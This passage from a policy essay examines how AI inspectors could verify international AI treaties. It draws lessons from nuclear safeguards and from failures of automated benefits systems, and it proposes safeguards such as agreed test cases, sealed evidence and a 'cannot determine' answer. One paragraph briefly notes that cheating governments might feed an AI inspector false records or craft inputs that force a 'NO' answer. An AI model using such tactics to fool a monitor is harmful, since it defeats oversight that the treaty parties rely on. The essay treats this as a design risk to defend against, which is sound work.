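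AI already has a modest role in this work. Krawec explains that the agency's system for collecting public information uses AI to rank each item by its likely relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that a tool now entering use at Euratom, the European nuclear authority, cuts the number of surveillance video events that inspectors have to review by 98% without missing anything important. According to Citizen Portal, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has denied that an AI platform determines its conclusions and said that inspectors draw them.

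The agency can also decline to reach a conclusion. In 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had an old form of agreement that restricts inspectors and was meant for countries with very little nuclear material. The IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion for such states, which is different from accusing them of cheating.

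In January, the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access to the affected facilities, it "would not be able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no material (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections untenable. The agency had stated what it did not know and what it would need in order to find out.

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, the agency's Board of Governors may report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Disputes about the agreement can go to arbitration, except disputes about this finding. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the system because inspected states have little power to contest its enforcement decisions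 and great powers dominate what happens next.

The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests leaves more of the judgement to governments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a network of about 300 monitoring stations, according to Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*. Computers produce preliminary lists of events, analysts correct them, and the organisation sends the results to member states. It may filter out events that look natural, but under the treaty the states make the final judgement on whether an explosion was nuclear.

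A state that suspects a test can ask another state to explain an event, and that state has 48 hours to answer. An on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes from the 51-member Executive Council. Nobody has used this inspection procedure yet, because the treaty has not entered into force.

This division of labour protects the organisation's reputation for neutrality, and a false alarm in its data is not an accusation. But it does not protect against governments that want to believe the worst. Blix also left the final judgement to governments in 2003, and two of them went to war over weapons that did not exist. An AI inspector that only supplied data would not make false accusations itself, but governments still could.

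### Where the comparison with benefit claimants fails

States should be able to prevent some of the failures that people on benefits could not. They negotiate the rules they will have to follow, so they can refuse an ambiguous clause or an unfair method of counting, and they can test the inspector for months before accepting it. They also have lawyers, engineers and intelligence agencies, and a false accusation is serious enough that a government will pay for a proper defence. Amato's lawyers had to persuade a court to look at a method that had been running for years, whereas State B could have tested the averaging rule itself before signing.

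States also usually do their own checking. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in treaties between two parties, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create an international agency but preserve independent verification by the United States and China. If each country built its own AI inspector from the treaty text, disagreements between the inspectors would reveal many ambiguities and encoding errors. Weaker states would have more trouble building their own inspectors, so their position would be closer to that of a benefits claimant.

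In other respects states are worse off. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides have consented to its jurisdiction, so State B might have nowhere to appeal. Robodebt's victims eventually received refunds from a government that was subject to its own courts, but no one can order State A to resume a treaty it has abandoned.

The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles in 1987, shows how much an accusation can matter. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not publicly identify the missile until 2017. Russia denied the charge and complained about the lack of evidence. The United States withdrew in 2019. NATO governments accepted that the accusation was true, but a false one could lead to the same result, and the treaty would be hard to rebuild.

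Treaty inspectors also face far more capable cheats than most benefits systems do. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government breaking an AI treaty would devote substantial resources to defeating the checks. It might feed the inspector false records or find inputs that make the model answer "NO". Missed violations therefore matter more, and governments will not accept every safeguard that protects the accused.

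### The case for a narrow automatic rule

There are serious arguments against giving an inspector plenty of discretion, although the failures in benefits systems might suggest doing so. With a fixed numerical cap, each government knows what it may do before it spends billions on a data centre. The cap also applies equally to friends and enemies, whereas governments can put pressure on human inspectors or choose their own.

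Narrow checks are also less intrusive. A plan in War on the Rocks would give a technical secretariat governed by both sides narrowly specified records or reports of chip use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors from rival countries inside AI companies, where they could watch employees work. These inspectors might detect subtle violations, but they would also learn trade secrets that nobody could erase from their memories. An AI inspector that counts operations and then deletes the data would retain much less information.

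Inspectors enforcing the INF Treaty succeeded with a simple measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The treaty banned only one of them, the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart without opening a warhead by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted.

The neutron measurement worked because it closely tracked the difference that mattered. A quarterly average is just as simple, predictable and impartial, but it measures the wrong thing. AI treaties may often lack a good physical measure, particularly if they ban dangerous abilities as well as large amounts of computing. A narrow check can also miss everything outside its scope. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, finds no known major failures in the mature nuclear systems, but notes that early IAEA safeguards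 concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

A narrow rule therefore makes sense wherever the treaty names something countable, and ordinary code should do the counting. Shumailov and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model now, was right only 35% of the time when it checked solutions to a mathematical colouring puzzle, but more often wrote correct code to do the checking. Models are more useful for reading unstructured material, such as a plan for training a new system. What they find there should lead people to ask questions, because neither government can predict a model's findings as well as it can predict a sum.

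### Design choices tested against past failures

Governments could agree on a set of test cases while negotiating the treaty. Each would describe a set of facts and state the correct finding, and the inspector would have to get every case right before the treaty took effect. State A's peak in May and State B's busy January would be obvious cases to include. Robodebt would have failed a test with one student who worked for half the year, as long as the expected answer came from the Social Security Act and not the staff manual.

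Test cases could also have exposed the Dutch all-or-nothing reading. If members of parliament had been asked in 2005 what a parent who paid €11,000 of an €11,300 bill should repay, they would have had to choose publicly between €265 and €10,000. States negotiating a treaty have an advantage, because they can make their agreed answers part of it. International law also requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning. But negotiators will not think of every case, and they may leave out the most contentious ones to reach a deal.

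A positive finding should open a consultation and carry no automatic penalty. Michigan's automatic fraud findings and the seizure of Amato's tax refund show the danger of automatic penalties. Under a rule like the test-ban treaty's, the accused state would see the details first and have a fixed time to reply. The first step could be to obtain monthly figures or count the chips again. If a state was suspected of hiding a data centre, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that public information, such as news reports, could help to reveal it, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

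Consultation takes time, which a cheating state could use to finish training a forbidden model. For urgent cases, the treaty could allow a short, reversible measure, such as pausing one suspicious computation for a few days. This would still harm a compliant state, but much less than sanctions or the end of the treaty would.

The evidence behind each finding should remain sealed but available to a neutral reviewer. This is especially important with a stateless model, because it keeps no memory of what it inspected. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which the inspected party keeps the full records and gives the other side only signed codes that would expose any later alteration. A neutral reviewer with access to such records could have helped the subpostmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's figures.

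Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine disputed material inside the neutral data centre and report only a one-word judgement. To protect secrets, the treaty might bar them from working for any government or major AI company for several years. The reviewer must also be free to question the rule itself, unlike the officer who checked Amato's debt. A seal proves only that nobody has changed a record since it was made, so the reviewer would still need other evidence that the record was accurate and complete.

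An AI inspector should be allowed to answer "cannot determine", which the two-answer design does not permit. Robodebt's procedure had no such answer and turned missing evidence into debts. The IAEA's experience with the 15 states suggests that an inspector can admit ignorance without causing a crisis. If 5% of the 10,000 annual checks ended this way, 500 would need follow-up, and finer data might settle most of them automatically.

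If the inspector can answer that it could not decide, a dishonest government could exploit this by withholding data whenever it broke the rules. The inspector should therefore report why it could not decide. If the agreed data were too coarse, neither party is at fault and the next step is to get better data. If one party blocked access, the other should be able to take the matter to a political body. The treaty also has to specify what the parties may do while a question is unresolved, because Blix's careful refusal to conclude that Iraq had weapons did not stop the invasion.

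Both parties should control changes to the inspector. Australia's system kept cancelling payments for more than two years after the law changed from "must" to "may", and a 2019 upgrade left English speed cameras out of sync with their signs. Any treaty amendment, software update or model replacement would require both governments' approval and a new run of the agreed test cases. Hardware attestation would let each government confirm that the approved version was running. Each check should also apply the rules in force at the time of the activity, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI agents in general. That alone would have cleared State B of the charge based on January.

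Joint control gives each side a veto, and State A would have good reason to veto any change to a rule that had let it exceed the cap. Either party should therefore be able to suspend findings under a disputed rule until they agree on a new one. An agency can switch off a faulty penalty, but switching off an inspector would give a state the chance to cheat undetected. During a suspension, the system should keep collecting and sealing records so that the parties can check that period once they have corrected the rule.
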